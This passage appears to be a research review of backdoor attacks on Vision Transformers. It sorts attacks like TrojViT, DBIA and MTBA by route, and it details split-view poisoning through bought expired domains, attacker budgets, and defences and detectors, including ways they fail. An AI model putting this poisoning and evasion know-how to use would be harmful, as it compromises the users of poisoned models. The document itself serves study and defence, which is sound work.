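Ma and colleagues write that most existing backdoor attacks on ViTs are based on data poisoning. They support this with a table of five attacks, BadViT, TrojViT, SWARM, DBIA and MTBA (which puts several triggers into one dataset), and classify all five as data poisoning. "Most" implies that there are exceptions, but the table has no examples of training manipulation or parameter editing. DF-LoGiT is one exception, since it needs no images.

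Ma and colleagues published the survey in *Foundations and Trends in Privacy and Security* in September 2025. Their preprint with the journal version's title repeats the claim and all five labels, so they don't seem to have reconsidered the classification.

Ma and colleagues found papers with a keyword search and then filtered them by hand. The resulting table is incomplete and omits, for example, Megatron and EDT, both from 2024. They mention the 2022 papers by Subramanya and colleagues and by Doan and colleagues only as work on defences, although both groups also ran poisoning attacks on ViTs.

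### MTBA: ten triggers in one dataset

In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) studied multi-trigger backdoor attacks (MTBAs), in which several attackers poison the same dataset or one attacker uses several triggers. They added each of ten triggers from earlier attacks, including BadNets and WaNet, to a different subset of CIFAR-10 images and gave all the altered images the same target label. They then trained two convolutional networks and two ViTs on the poisoned dataset. The ViTs started from public checkpoints and needed only five to ten passes of fine-tuning.

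With 10% of the images poisoned, or 1% for each trigger, the average success rate over all ten triggers and four models was 98.5%, so the triggers hardly interfered with one another. When the attackers wanted different target classes, chosen at random, the average was 86.4%. With a shared target but only 0.2% of the images poisoned, each trigger appeared on ten of the 50,000 images, and the average fell to 33.3%. The strongest trigger, which uses a different pattern for each image, still worked 90.3% of the time at this rate.

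Li, He and colleagues also poisoned 10% of a 20-class subset of ImageNet and reported results for five triggers. On ViT-Base, four succeeded on 95.8% to 99.7% of images, and the fifth succeeded on 43.9%. All five succeeded less often on a ResNet-50.

Adding the triggers one after another, with more training each time, worked less well. On a ResNet-18, the success rate of a one-pixel trigger fell from 91.9% to 41.0% after training with the next trigger, and to 2.5% after training with another.

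MTBA is data poisoning by any definition, because the backdoors form through ordinary training on altered images. It less clearly belongs in a table of ViT attacks. Ma and colleagues write that multi-trigger attacks exploit the way ViTs process data, but Li, He and colleagues used the same ten triggers on convolutional networks. If testing an attack on ViTs is enough to make it a ViT attack, then BadNets, WaNet and the hidden-trigger attack should count too.

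### Sorting the five attacks again

The survey's labels make sense if an attack counts as data poisoning whenever it uses triggered images. All five attacks do:

- BadViT and MTBA put them in the victim's training set.
- SWARM uses them to compute two of its three losses.
- DBIA fine-tunes a released model on them.
- TrojViT uses them to choose which weights to change.

The wording of the original papers may have encouraged this reading. Lv and colleagues call DBIA's surrogate dataset poisoned and say that a backdoor attack in general "poisons a dataset". Zheng and colleagues call the model that TrojViT alters a "poisoned ViT", although their attacker has no training data to poison. Yang and colleagues write that backdoor attacks typically result from poisoned samples in a training set, then present SWARM, which works differently.

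Only BadViT and MTBA are clearly data poisoning if the attacks are sorted by what the attacker must control. SWARM requires control of the prompt tuning, DBIA requires further training of a finished model, and TrojViT requires changing stored weights.

Ma and colleagues sort attacks this way in their chapter on language models. They define training manipulation as interfering with the training process, and parameter modification as changing a model's parameters directly, typically in a small subset of neurons. They classify BadEdit, which edits a language model using a little data, as parameter modification, so an attack in that chapter can use some data without counting as data poisoning. By the same definitions, SWARM would be training manipulation and TrojViT would be parameter modification. DBIA could be either, since its attacker fine-tunes a small set of neurons.

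### TrojViT under three labels

Zheng and colleagues present TrojViT as an alternative to data poisoning. They point out that TrojViT does not require access to the victim's training data, unlike the attacks tested by Subramanya and colleagues and by Doan and colleagues. TrojViT's attacker flips bits in a running model, so the victim does not train on anything the attacker made.

Ma and colleagues label TrojViT data poisoning, although they also mention that it works by flipping bits. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later survey of attacks on robots, self-driving cars and other systems that act in the physical world, classifies TrojViT as training manipulation and says it works "without training-time poisoning". The survey's section on backdoors in image models also covers two more of the five attacks, putting BadViT under data poisoning and SWARM under training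 manipulation.

Li, Zheng and colleagues define training manipulation as manipulating the objectives or procedures of training. The label fits SWARM but is odd for TrojViT, because they describe the version of TrojViT that flips bits in a running model, which changes neither. It would better suit the version with a dishonest developer. They probably chose it because their section has only two groups, and data poisoning would have been a worse fit.

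The two surveys use different labels even though they share several authors, including Xingjun Ma and Yu-Gang Jiang, which suggests that the classification was never very firm.

Abbasi and colleagues have a separate group for modified parameters. It includes OneFlip, another attack that flips stored bits, and TrojViT would fit there too. They still call dataset poisoning the "most intensively studied" way to insert a backdoor in computer vision. This claim covers all kinds of image models, and they don't support it with a count.

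### A wider selection

The following table adds twelve attacks that researchers designed for ViTs or tested on them. It is only a selection, so its proportions are not estimates for the whole literature.

| Attack | Designed for ViTs | Uses triggered images | What the attacker must control | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | no | yes | training images and labels | data poisoning |
| Hidden-trigger attack | no | yes, to make the poison | training images | data poisoning |
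| WaNet | no | yes | training images and labels | data poisoning (borderline) |
| MTBA | no | yes | training images and labels | data poisoning |
| BadViT | yes | yes | training images and labels | data poisoning |
| Megatron | yes | yes, to make the poison | training images | data poisoning |
| SWARM | yes | yes | prompt tuning and the running model | training manipulation |
| AIBA | yes | yes | the training run | training manipulation |
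| PASTA | yes | yes | the training run | training manipulation |
| VIPER | yes | yes | the training of an add-on | training manipulation |
| DBIA | yes | yes | further training of a finished model | training manipulation |
| Poison-then-Hide | no | yes | further training of a finished model | training manipulation |
| TrojViT | yes | yes, to choose the weights | stored weights | parameter editing |
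| OneFlip | no | yes, to design the trigger | one stored bit | parameter editing |
| Sparse Backdoor | no | yes, to design the trigger | stored weights | parameter editing |
| EDT | no | no | the model's structure | parameter editing (loosely) |
| DF-LoGiT | yes | no | stored weights | parameter editing |

Fifteen of the 17 attacks use triggered images. The exceptions are DF-LoGiT and EDT. EDT needs only the trigger patch and one ordinary image of the target class. If using triggered images counts as data poisoning, then almost all the attacks qualify, including those whose victims never train on the attacker's images.

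A narrower version of this rule, which requires triggered images in the victim's training set, wrongly excludes the hidden-trigger attack and Megatron because their published images don't show the full trigger. Both are data poisoning in the strict sense, since the attacker supplies only images.

Of the 17 attacks, six are data poisoning, six are training manipulation and five are parameter editing, based on what the attacker must control. WaNet and DBIA are borderline. Data poisoning would drop to five if WaNet counted as training manipulation, because the WaNet paper assumes the attacker controls training. It would rise to seven if WaNet stayed and DBIA were added, since Gong and colleagues' description of DBIA suggests that it is data poisoning.

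Of the nine attacks designed for ViTs, only BadViT and Megatron use data poisoning. The other four poisoning attacks are general methods that researchers later tried on ViTs. So whether most attacks on ViTs use data poisoning depends heavily on whether these general methods are counted.

The share of attacks that use data poisoning also depends on what counts as one attack. MTBA takes up one row, but it combines ten triggers, eight of which have no row of their own. Counting those eight as separate attacks in place of MTBA would bring data poisoning to 13 of 24 attacks, a narrow majority. Counting benchmarks that run many standard poisoning attacks on a ViT could raise the share further, even if none of those attacks is new.

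### Two opposite descriptions of the field

Researchers who design these attacks have also disagreed about which kind is common. Yuan and colleagues' 2023 conference slides on BadViT say that earlier work had covered "model-poisoning based backdoor attacks" on ViTs but left a gap in data poisoning. Shen and colleagues' 2026 paper on DF-LoGiT says instead that existing ViT attacks "largely rely on poisoned-data training" and that the gap is in attacks without data.

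In this selection, Yuan and colleagues were right about attacks designed for ViTs, since the two that came before BadViT, DBIA and TrojViT, don't use data poisoning. But researchers had already tested standard poisoning attacks on ViTs in 2022. Yuan and colleagues knew of this work, since they tested BadViT against Doan and colleagues' defence. They probably meant that no poisoning attack had exploited attention.

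Shen and colleagues correctly cite Subramanya and colleagues' tests and BadViT as examples of attacks through poisoned training data. Their review of earlier work then groups these with AIBA and TrojViT, and concludes that all of them rely on "data-driven optimization or fine-tuning". This description is true of TrojViT, but it covers much more than data poisoning. The broader category suits their purpose because DF-LoGiT, unlike these attacks, uses no data.

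A shift towards data poisoning between 2023 and 2026 doesn't explain the difference. Of the attacks in the table designed for ViTs after BadViT, only Megatron is data poisoning, while SWARM, AIBA, PASTA, VIPER and DF-LoGiT are not. Neither group counted the published attacks, and each was introducing an attack of the kind it described as missing, which gave it a reason to stress how common the other kind was.

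## Why researchers choose data poisoning

Data poisoning is the standard way to test whether a ViT is vulnerable to backdoors, even though many attacks designed for ViTs work differently. No published study appears to have examined why, for example by asking researchers how they chose their attacks. The usual explanations are that attackers can easily access training images, that poisoning experiments need few resources and are easy to compare, and that researchers are used to thinking of backdoors this way. The evidence for each is indirect and comes from the motives and resource requirements reported in papers and the kinds of attack that shared software supports.

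### Buying part of a web-scale dataset

An attacker who alters public images doesn't have to break into the victim's systems. For years, though, researchers assumed that the altered images would end up in someone's training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites dozens of studies that start from this assumption, then examines whether an attacker could really make that happen.

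Carlini and colleagues' main attack, split-view poisoning, exploits the way maintainers distribute large image datasets. The maintainers of datasets such as LAION-400M, which contains about 400 million captioned pictures, often don't publish the pictures themselves, for reasons of storage, privacy and copyright. They publish a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from the original websites. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and serve different pictures from the same addresses. Later users then download these pictures instead of the ones the maintainers saw.

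To find out how much an attacker could buy, they looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022 and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. For $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset, which is about 41,000 images for LAION-400M. For $1,000, the share ranged from 0.02% to 0.79% and was generally larger in older datasets. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had already expired.

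The attack affects only people who download the pictures after the attacker buys the expired domains. To measure how often this happens, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error instead of a picture. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They then simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. An attacker can't change the captions, so they looked for addresses whose captions already mentioned the target class and replaced 1,000 of the pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset. They trained a CLIP model with a ViT on the result. In 60% of cases, the model gave the attacker's label to a picture chosen in advance. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter treat a chosen picture as explicit, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

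Neither test used a trigger. A backdoor has to work on pictures the attacker has never seen, which is probably harder than changing the label a model gives one known picture. Most backdoor tests on ViT classifiers poison between 1% and 10% of the images, and lower rates often fail, but $1,000 wasn't enough to buy 1% of any of the ten datasets. Models trained on captions may need less poison, since Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which 0.001% was enough for some attacks, including backdoors. It is unclear whether a trigger needs a certain share of the data or only a certain number of examples. BadViT worked with 2,560 altered images, far fewer than the 41,000 that $60 would buy.

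The evidence that attackers can easily access training data is strong for models trained on captioned web images, but weaker for the ordinary classifiers in most ViT backdoor papers. It can't explain why researchers started with data poisoning, because BadNets appeared in 2017, six years before anyone had measured how much of a web-scale dataset an attacker could buy. It does give researchers a reason to continue. Karayalçin and colleagues, for example, mention the practical risk to web-scale datasets in the introduction to their 2026 paper.

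Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the attack. They searched for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, only one domain with more than ten images matched, and its new owner was showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in a sample of the changed domains in LAION-400M.

### Fixes since 2023

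Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets and suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of every picture. A download program can then discard any file whose hash doesn't match the published one. Six of the ten datasets now come with hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

However, a published hash protects only users who check it. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. Three large datasets that came out after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

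A strict hash check would also discard many pictures. In 2023, 2.9 million of CC3M's original pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash as in 2018. The other 1.8 million, about 60% of those still available, would fail the check, although most had probably changed only because a website resized or re-encoded them. A looser fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker could design a poisoned picture to match it.

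Other people can change what an open-web link leads to. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoids this problem by storing copies of its images. This is easier for pictures in the public domain, since copyright is one reason other maintainers publish only links.

Some datasets are still distributed as lists of links. *Theia* (2026) downloaded 100,000 images from the links in Incidents1M, a dataset of labels and web addresses. Its downloader replaces dead links with others from the list and rejects incomplete files and error pages, but these checks alone wouldn't catch an intact picture that a domain's new owner had put at the old address. Nobody seems to have published a more recent count of how many datasets provide hashes or how many users check them.

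### Small and private datasets

Split-view poisoning requires a public list of addresses. If a hospital fine-tunes a ViT on its own X-rays, no such list exists, so buying domains doesn't help the attacker. The attacker could still poison the public data used to train the original checkpoint, but the backdoor would have to survive the hospital's fine-tuning. Truong and colleagues tested this situation in 2020, with a poisoned public dataset and a smaller, clean internal one.

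An attacker can also supply some of the private data. In *Wicked Oddities* (2024), the victim collects each class from a different supplier, and one supplier is malicious. For a face recognition system, for example, each person might send in their own photographs. The attacker can't see the other suppliers' pictures or the victim's model. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) also assumes that the victim combines data from several sources, so the attacker controls only some of the images, classes or types of picture.

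A data supplier could easily reach the poisoning rates that researchers test. In a set of 3,000 pet photographs, a 1% rate means 30 poisoned pictures. Becoming a supplier is harder, and both papers assume that the attacker already is one.

Poisoning training data often seems to be difficult in practice. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) reports on a questionnaire about how people use AI at work. Access to training data was often restricted, and the paper concludes that research on poisoning and backdoors assumes attackers can alter an unrealistically large share of the data. Access to the models was often restricted too, which is a problem for attackers who need to know or change the weights. The paper also mentions earlier reports of real poisoning cases, but doesn't say that any of them involved a ViT.

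### What an experiment costs

A basic poisoning experiment is simple to set up because it needs only ordinary training code and a short program to alter the images. The same altered images work for both a ViT and a convolutional network, whereas DF-LoGiT's edits depend on the attention heads of a ViT.

Data poisoning can take hours of computation. Guo and colleagues measured how long different attacks on a ViT took to reach their reported success rates. Fine-tuning on BadNets images took 2.4 hours for GTSRB and 10.9 hours for CIFAR-10, and training from scratch took 5.9 and 15.6 hours. They skipped training from scratch on ImageNet because it exceeded their budget. The parameter-editing attacks EDT and DF-LoGiT need almost no computing time, so computing time can't explain why researchers prefer data poisoning, though it might explain why so many of them use small datasets.

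Fully testing a bit-flip attack requires suitable memory hardware, which may discourage realistic tests. But researchers can simulate the attack instead, as Zheng and colleagues did with TrojViT, which they published without flipping bits in real memory.

Hardware results are also harder to reproduce because, as Roy and colleagues' tests showed, they depend on the memory module. A poisoned dataset is a set of files that anyone can copy exactly.

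### Benchmarks built around altered images

BackdoorBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, makes data poisoning especially convenient. To add a new poisoning attack, a researcher only has to define how the trigger changes an image. The software selects images according to the chosen poisoning rate, applies the trigger, changes the labels and produces a poisoned dataset. Another module handles attacks that control the training and outputs a backdoored model and its trigger, but BackdoorBench has no separate module for attacks that edit stored weights.

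Wu and colleagues list 12 of the 20 attacks in the 2024 version as data poisoning, seven as attacks that control the training, and one as both. They chose attacks that were either classic or recently published at leading conferences and journals, and that were easy to implement and reproduce. They left out methods with many steps or settings, or whose results varied too much between runs.

The second criterion may help explain why the collection contains no bit-flip attacks, which had existed since at least 2019. These attacks have several steps and, in a realistic test, depend on a particular piece of memory. Researchers could still test many of the benchmark's defences on a model with edited weights, because those defences take a finished model and some clean images.

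BackdoorBench also provides poisoned images and trained models for download. Users choose a dataset, one of four architectures (including ViT-Base), an attack and a poisoning rate. This saves other researchers a lot of training and influences what they study. Karayalçin and colleagues used these ViTs to reduce the computation they needed, and they write that they chose attacks based on which models were available for download. This is the clearest stated example of a benchmark determining which backdoors a ViT study covers, although it shows only one group's choice.

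Another benchmark, by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, is even more specific to attacks that alter images. Researchers submit 100 batches of poisoned images for testing. To appear on the leaderboard, they must also put their poisoned datasets online so that others can check the results, which means an attack like TrojViT cannot qualify because it has no poisoned dataset.

It's hard to tell how much of data poisoning's popularity comes from the benchmarks. BackdoorBench, which started with eight attacks and has added 12 more, favours well-known methods, so it partly reflects what was already popular. But with the tools available, a researcher can test a new defence against a dozen poisoning attacks with little extra work, whereas they would have to build a comparable set of edited models themselves.

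### Definitions that begin with training data

Some papers define backdoor attacks in a way that excludes methods other than data poisoning. Karayalçin and colleagues first describe them as attacks that aim to corrupt a small part of the training dataset with a trigger. Later in the paper, they list TrojViT among the backdoor attacks on ViTs and describe it as flipping bits in the weights, which doesn't fit their definition.

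In the EDT paper's review of earlier work, Guo and colleagues write that attackers insert backdoors by modifying part of the training dataset and changing the labels, although their own attack does neither. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) treats backdoors as a major branch of the poisoning literature and cites a classification by NIST, the US standards agency, in which poisoning is a type of attack on training.

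These definitions probably come from BadNets, which made altered training images the standard example. But other researchers have used broader definitions for years. Truong and colleagues, for example, distinguished all three routes in 2020 and then chose to study poisoned data. Since researchers can know about all three routes and still choose data poisoning, the narrow definitions are weak evidence that they choose it out of habit. The definitions may matter more for readers, who could conclude that a model trained on clean data can't have a backdoor.

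### The case against data poisoning

Zheng and colleagues argue that data poisoning is unrealistic because attackers typically can't access the victim's training data. Even if they can, the victim may scan the dataset and remove the poisoned images before training. They also object that most earlier attacks on ViTs need a slow training phase. They think a model's weights are easier to get than its training data, because most users can't afford to train a ViT, so they download one. An attacker might also steal a private model's weights, for example by observing the hardware while the model runs.

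Guo and colleagues make a similar argument about large pretrained models. The datasets used to train these models are usually private, and they consider it unrealistic to collect and manipulate so many images even when the data is public. They also found that BadNets needed more poisoned images and more training time to exceed a 90% success rate on larger models. They conclude that an attacker with a limited budget needs a method that requires no training data or retraining, and that public checkpoints make such a method possible.

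The argument about access is right for many models, but not all. Carlini and colleagues trained their ViT on a public list of images, and an attacker who buys a few domains can change the images there without collecting the rest of the dataset. But changing those images doesn't affect an existing checkpoint, so an attacker who wants to put a backdoor in a particular finished model has to change the model itself, as Zheng and colleagues and Guo and colleagues propose.

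Scanning can work if it's done well, but nobody can check hundreds of millions of web pictures by hand. Comparing hashes is more useful for a downloaded checkpoint, where any mismatch is a warning, than for web pictures, where most mismatches are probably harmless, as the figures for CC3M suggest. Hash comparison therefore makes a developer's altered copy of someone else's checkpoint easier to catch than poisoned web pictures, but it doesn't help against bits flipped in memory.

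The argument about retraining costs applies only to attackers who train the model themselves in order to release it. In data poisoning, the victim runs and pays for the training, and would have trained the model anyway. Researchers also bear the cost, because they have to play both attacker and victim in an experiment. This may be why the cost looks so important in Guo and colleagues' comparison, where they ran all the training.

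The finding that larger models need more poisoned images matters more to an attacker who only supplies data. But Guo and colleagues tested this with only one attack. They also point out that larger models use larger training datasets, so the number of poisoned images could rise without their share of the dataset rising. Carlini and colleagues needed only 1,000 poisoned images in a dataset of about 400 million, though for a different kind of attack.

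### Attacker budgets compared

The following table shows what several attacks require. For data poisoning, the images listed are those that the attacker alters in the victim's dataset. For the other attacks, they are the images that the attacker uses to prepare the backdoor.

| Attack and model | Images | Weights the attacker changes | Bits flipped | Knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
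| BadNets, ViT-Base | 600 altered | none | none | the victim's classes | training images and labels |
| BadViT, DeiT-T | 2,560 altered | none | none | architecture, weights, some training data | training images and labels |
| Split-view poisoning, CLIP with ViT | 1,000 altered | none | none | public addresses and captions | expired domains |
| SWARM, ViT | 800 per task | 51 prompts and a classification layer | none | the whole model | prompt tuning and the running model |
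| DBIA, DeiT-S | 2,000 surrogate images | about 440,000 | about 1.9 million | architecture and weights | a way to release the model |
| TrojViT, DeiT-S | 384 test images | 213 | 880 | architecture and weights | memory, or a way to release the model |
| OneFlip, ViT-Base | 1,024 clean images | 1 | 1 | architecture and weights | a program on the victim's machine |
| EDT, ViT | 1 target image | none, but adds a table | none | architecture and weights | a way to release the model |
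| DF-LoGiT, DeiT-S | none | calculated edits throughout the model | none in memory | architecture and weights | a way to release the model |

The rows differ too much to rank. The BadNets attack had to work for only one source class, while BadViT's trigger had to work on images from any class. The split-view poisoning test changed the label of one chosen picture without a trigger, so it was not a backdoor attack. SWARM's 800 images come from much smaller datasets than ImageNet. The figures for DBIA's weights and bits come from Zheng and colleagues' own run of the attack. The bit figure is the number of bits that differ between two saved models, and nobody has to flip those bits in memory.

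Despite these differences, the table shows that the number of images or weights isn't enough to determine which route is easiest. DF-LoGiT needs no images, but it requires someone to use the altered model. An attacker using split-view poisoning has to wait for someone to download the pictures and train on them, though the attacker doesn't need access to any model.

Zheng and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison, with the small DeiT, ImageNet and triggers of the same size:

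| Attack, as run by Zheng and colleagues | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning attack from Subramanya and colleagues | 77.78% | 61.40% | about 230,000 |
| Poisoning attack from Doan and colleagues | 77.48% | 98.53% | about 410,000 |
| TrojViT | 79.19% | 99.96% | 213 |

TrojViT has the best result in every column, but the last column matters only to some attackers. Each additional weight makes the attack harder for an attacker who has to flip bits in memory. If the victim trains on poisoned images, the victim's own software changes the weights, so it makes no difference to the attacker whether 200 of them change or all 22 million.

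## How each route fares against detection and later fine-tuning

The attacker's route determines what evidence a defender can find. In data poisoning, the altered images are in the victim's dataset. In training manipulation, the victim usually receives only a checkpoint and has to look for unusual weights or behaviour. Parameter editing leaves the same traces if the attacker alters the file before the victim downloads it. If an intact copy of the original exists, the altered file also won't match it. If the attacker instead flips bits in memory, the file stays intact and only the running copy differs.

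Only the people who train on the altered images can use them to detect the attack. If a publisher unknowingly trains a ViT on poisoned images, a user who downloads it has only the checkpoint to inspect, just like a victim of training manipulation.

### What a checksum can catch

A checksum is usually a cryptographic hash of the file. The user computes it for the downloaded file and compares it with the publisher's.

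Comparing a downloaded checkpoint's checksum with the publisher's reveals any change made after the publisher computed the checksum. If DBIA's insider replaces a clean checkpoint on a model-sharing site, or someone edits a copy with DF-LoGiT and passes it off as the original, the checksums differ. But an insider who can replace the file can probably also replace a checksum shown on the same page. The user therefore needs the checksum from another source, or a digital signature that only the publisher can produce.

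A checksum can only reveal changes made after the publisher computed it. If a publisher trains a ViT on web pictures that include some poisoned ones and then computes a checksum of the weights, the weights already contain the backdoor, so every exact copy has the backdoor and still matches the checksum. The same is true when the publisher is the attacker, as in PASTA. Hashes of training images can likewise reveal a picture that changed after the maintainers hashed it, but not one that an attacker had already poisoned.

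A checksum mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because fine-tuning a model, storing its weights with lower precision or saving them in another format also changes the checksum. Users can't check a fine-tuned model against the original's checksum, so the publisher of the fine-tuned model has to provide a new one.

Checking the file at download also misses bits that flip later in memory, as in OneFlip. A defender could hash the weights in memory at regular intervals, but the backdoor would work until the next check. An untrusted host, one of the two attackers in TrojViT's threat model, could report a false result.

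### How defences for convolutional networks do on ViTs

If the publisher's file already contains a backdoor, the defender needs a defence that looks for the backdoor itself. Most such defences come from work on convolutional networks. BackdoorBench groups them by what the defender has access to.

One group of defenses needs the poisoned dataset. For example, activation clustering compares the features of the images in each class, because poisoned images tend to form a second, smaller cluster in the target class. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) isolates the images that the model learns fastest and then trains the model to forget them. These defenses can only help against data poisoning, because in the other routes the victim doesn't have the triggered images.

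The other group of defenses needs only the finished model and some clean images, so in principle it can be used against any route. It includes Fine-Pruning and I-BAU. I-BAU searches for image changes that mislead the model and trains the model to resist them.

Wu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 16 defences on four architectures, including ViT-Base, but their published analysis of how architecture matters covers only three convolutional networks. The ViT results are on BackdoorBench's online leaderboard. Citing the leaderboard's CIFAR-100 results, Karayalçin and colleagues write that defences that work well on convolutional networks do much worse on ViTs.

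Three pruning defences in BackdoorBench (ANP, EP and BNP) use information from batch normalisation layers, which are common in convolutional networks but absent from standard ViTs. In the *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*, Wu and colleagues left ANP out of their tests on a convolutional network without these layers because ANP's developers had said it was unsuitable.

*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, also found that many defences transfer poorly. In one set of results for ViT-Base, the defences kept clean accuracy fairly high but lowered the attack success rate only to about 51% on average. On handwritten digits, many of them greatly reduced the clean accuracy of the ViT but not of the convolutional networks. On ImageNet, however, one defence brought the attack success rate on ViT-Base close to zero and kept clean accuracy high.

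*Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay* (2024) compared I-BAU and ABL with a new defence for fine-tuning ViTs, using 11 attacks. On one dataset, the averages were:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 66.0% |
| I-BAU | 57.3% | 53.2% |
| ABL | 34.9% | 59.9% |
| The paper's own defence | 1.0% | 64.3% |

Even BadNets, the simplest attack, succeeded on 91.8% of CIFAR-10 images after I-BAU and on all of them after ABL. The comparison may favour the new defence, since its developers ran all the tests. They didn't test TrojViT or DBIA, so the results don't show how the three defences handle edited weights or a manipulated checkpoint.

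Two papers from 2026 had more success with general approaches adapted to ViTs. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* adds a side branch to the network as a decoy for the backdoor. The branch normally consists of convolutions, but the version for ViTs uses six Transformer blocks. This defense reduced the success rate of BadNets to about 1% or less on three sizes of ViT, with little loss of clean accuracy. The paper suggests this worked because the models started from clean checkpoints, so they had learned the ordinary task before training on any poisoned data.

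*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) repaired a CLIP ViT that had learned backdoors from a CIFAR-10 training set in which 10% of the images were poisoned. The better of its method's two versions left an average attack success rate of 5.1%, by the paper's own measure, and lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points. Both papers tested only backdoors learned during fine-tuning on poisoned data.

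### A direction for the trigger

Karayalçin and colleagues wanted to understand how a ViT represents a trigger internally, in the hope that this would lead to better defences. Take a clean image x and the same image with the trigger, and let xₗ and tₗ be the values that the model computes for them at layer l. The backdoor direction at that layer is

rₗ = average of (tₗ − xₗ)

over many such pairs. The pictures differ in content, but each pair differs only in the trigger, so averaging should leave mainly the trigger's effect. The group computed one version of the direction from the class token alone and another from all the tokens.

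The first test of whether the direction controls the backdoor involved changing the model's calculation while it ran. The results are averages over 33 ViT-Base models from BackdoorBench whose backdoors worked on at least 90% of triggered images. Adding the all-token direction to clean images sent 93.7% of them to the target class, and subtracting it from triggered images restored the correct label for 53.8%. With the class token alone, these figures fell to 67.6% and 21.3%.

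They then removed the direction from the weights. With r scaled to length one, they replaced each matrix W that adds information to the tokens with

W − r rᵀ W

If the old matrix produced an output v, the new one produces v − (r · v)r. This has no component along r, so the layer can no longer send a signal in that direction. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The success rate fell below 5% for every attack except the Blended attack on CIFAR-100.

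This is strong evidence that a single direction controls the backdoor in these models, but it isn't a practical defence because finding the direction requires knowing the trigger.

The group also proposes a detector that needs neither the trigger nor any images. It relies on the idea that a backdoor can create a shortcut from the early layers to the target class. The classification layer has one row of weights for each class, cᵢ, which gives the direction that raises that class's score. The detector computes the absolute values of cᵢᵀW for the early layers. These show how directly the layers can push a token towards class i. Values above a threshold t add to the class's score, and the detector then calculates

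Z = (highest score − second-highest score) / spread

where the spread is the standard deviation of all scores except the highest, or t if that is larger. A Z above 3 signals a backdoor. For example, scores of 12 and 3 with a spread of 2 give a Z of 4.5, so the detector would flag the model and name the top class as the target.

The detector takes about a minute per model. It easily found WaNet and BPP, whose trigger reduces the number of colours in the picture. SSBA, which hides a different faint code in each picture, was often borderline. The detector failed completely on triggers that cover a small area. The result also depends on the threshold and the number of layers, and WaNet stood out under many more settings than SSBA. A defender who doesn't know the attack would have to choose these settings without such a comparison.

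This detector complements attention masking and PatchDrop, which mainly catch small local triggers. Its tests don't cover parameter editing, and they cover training manipulation only if WaNet is classed that way, as it is in BackdoorBench. Karayalçin and colleagues expect that an attacker who controls training could evade the detector fairly easily.

### BackdoorIDS: watching for a sudden change

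Test-time detectors examine each image as it arrives, so they don't need the training data. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one for pretrained encoders. These turn an image into an embedding, a vector that later parts of the system use to classify or describe the image.

BackdoorIDS gradually covers the picture and watches how the embedding changes. If the picture has a trigger, the embedding should stay almost the same while enough of the trigger remains visible, then change suddenly. For a clean picture, it should change more smoothly. The detector works as follows:

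1. Divide the picture into 16 by 16 squares and cover them one at a time in random order.
2. Compute the embedding at each stage, and keep the first three-quarters of the sequence.
3. Measure the average distance between the first five embeddings and multiply it by a fixed factor to get a radius.
4. Group embeddings that lie within this radius of one another, using a standard clustering method.
5. Flag the picture if the embeddings form more than one group.

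For a triggered picture, the first five embeddings are very close together, so the radius is small and the later jump splits the sequence.

Huang and colleagues tested BackdoorIDS against four attacks on encoders: BadEncoder, Drupe, BadCLIP and BadVision. Only BadCLIP and BadVision involved ViTs. BadCLIP attacks CLIP with a small optimised trigger. BadVision, from *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, uses a faint trigger over the whole image to attack the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. BackdoorIDS caught 95.8% of BadCLIP's triggered images on the ViT and 97% of BadVision's. In all four attacks, the attacker supplies a compromised encoder, so the tests mainly cover training manipulation. They don't include parameter editing.

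BackdoorIDS's main problem is false alarms. On the ViT, it flagged 25.8% of clean images in the BadCLIP test and 23.8% in the BadVision test. At the BadCLIP rates, 50,000 ImageNet images with triggers in 5% of them would produce about 2,400 correct alarms and 12,200 false ones. Counting every flagged image as an error lowered CLIP's clean accuracy from 61.4% to 46.9%. Heavy JPEG compression also stopped BackdoorIDS from detecting BadCLIP's triggers.

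### DetectViT: comparing the attention heads

The same group later developed a detector that uses the attention weights the model has already calculated. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that on clean images, the attention heads in a ViT layer usually attend to different areas but concentrate their attention to a similar degree. A trigger can disturb either pattern, so DetectViT calculates two scores from the class token's attention to the patches.

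The consistency score measures how much the heads in a layer attend to the same patches. For each pair of heads, the detector calculates the cosine similarity of their attention, which is 1 if both distribute it identically and 0 if they attend to entirely different patches. It averages these similarities within each layer and uses the highest average as the score. A small, prominent trigger raises the score because nearly all the heads attend to it.

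The other score measures whether some heads are much more focused than others. If a head gives a share aᵢ of its attention to patch i, its entropy is
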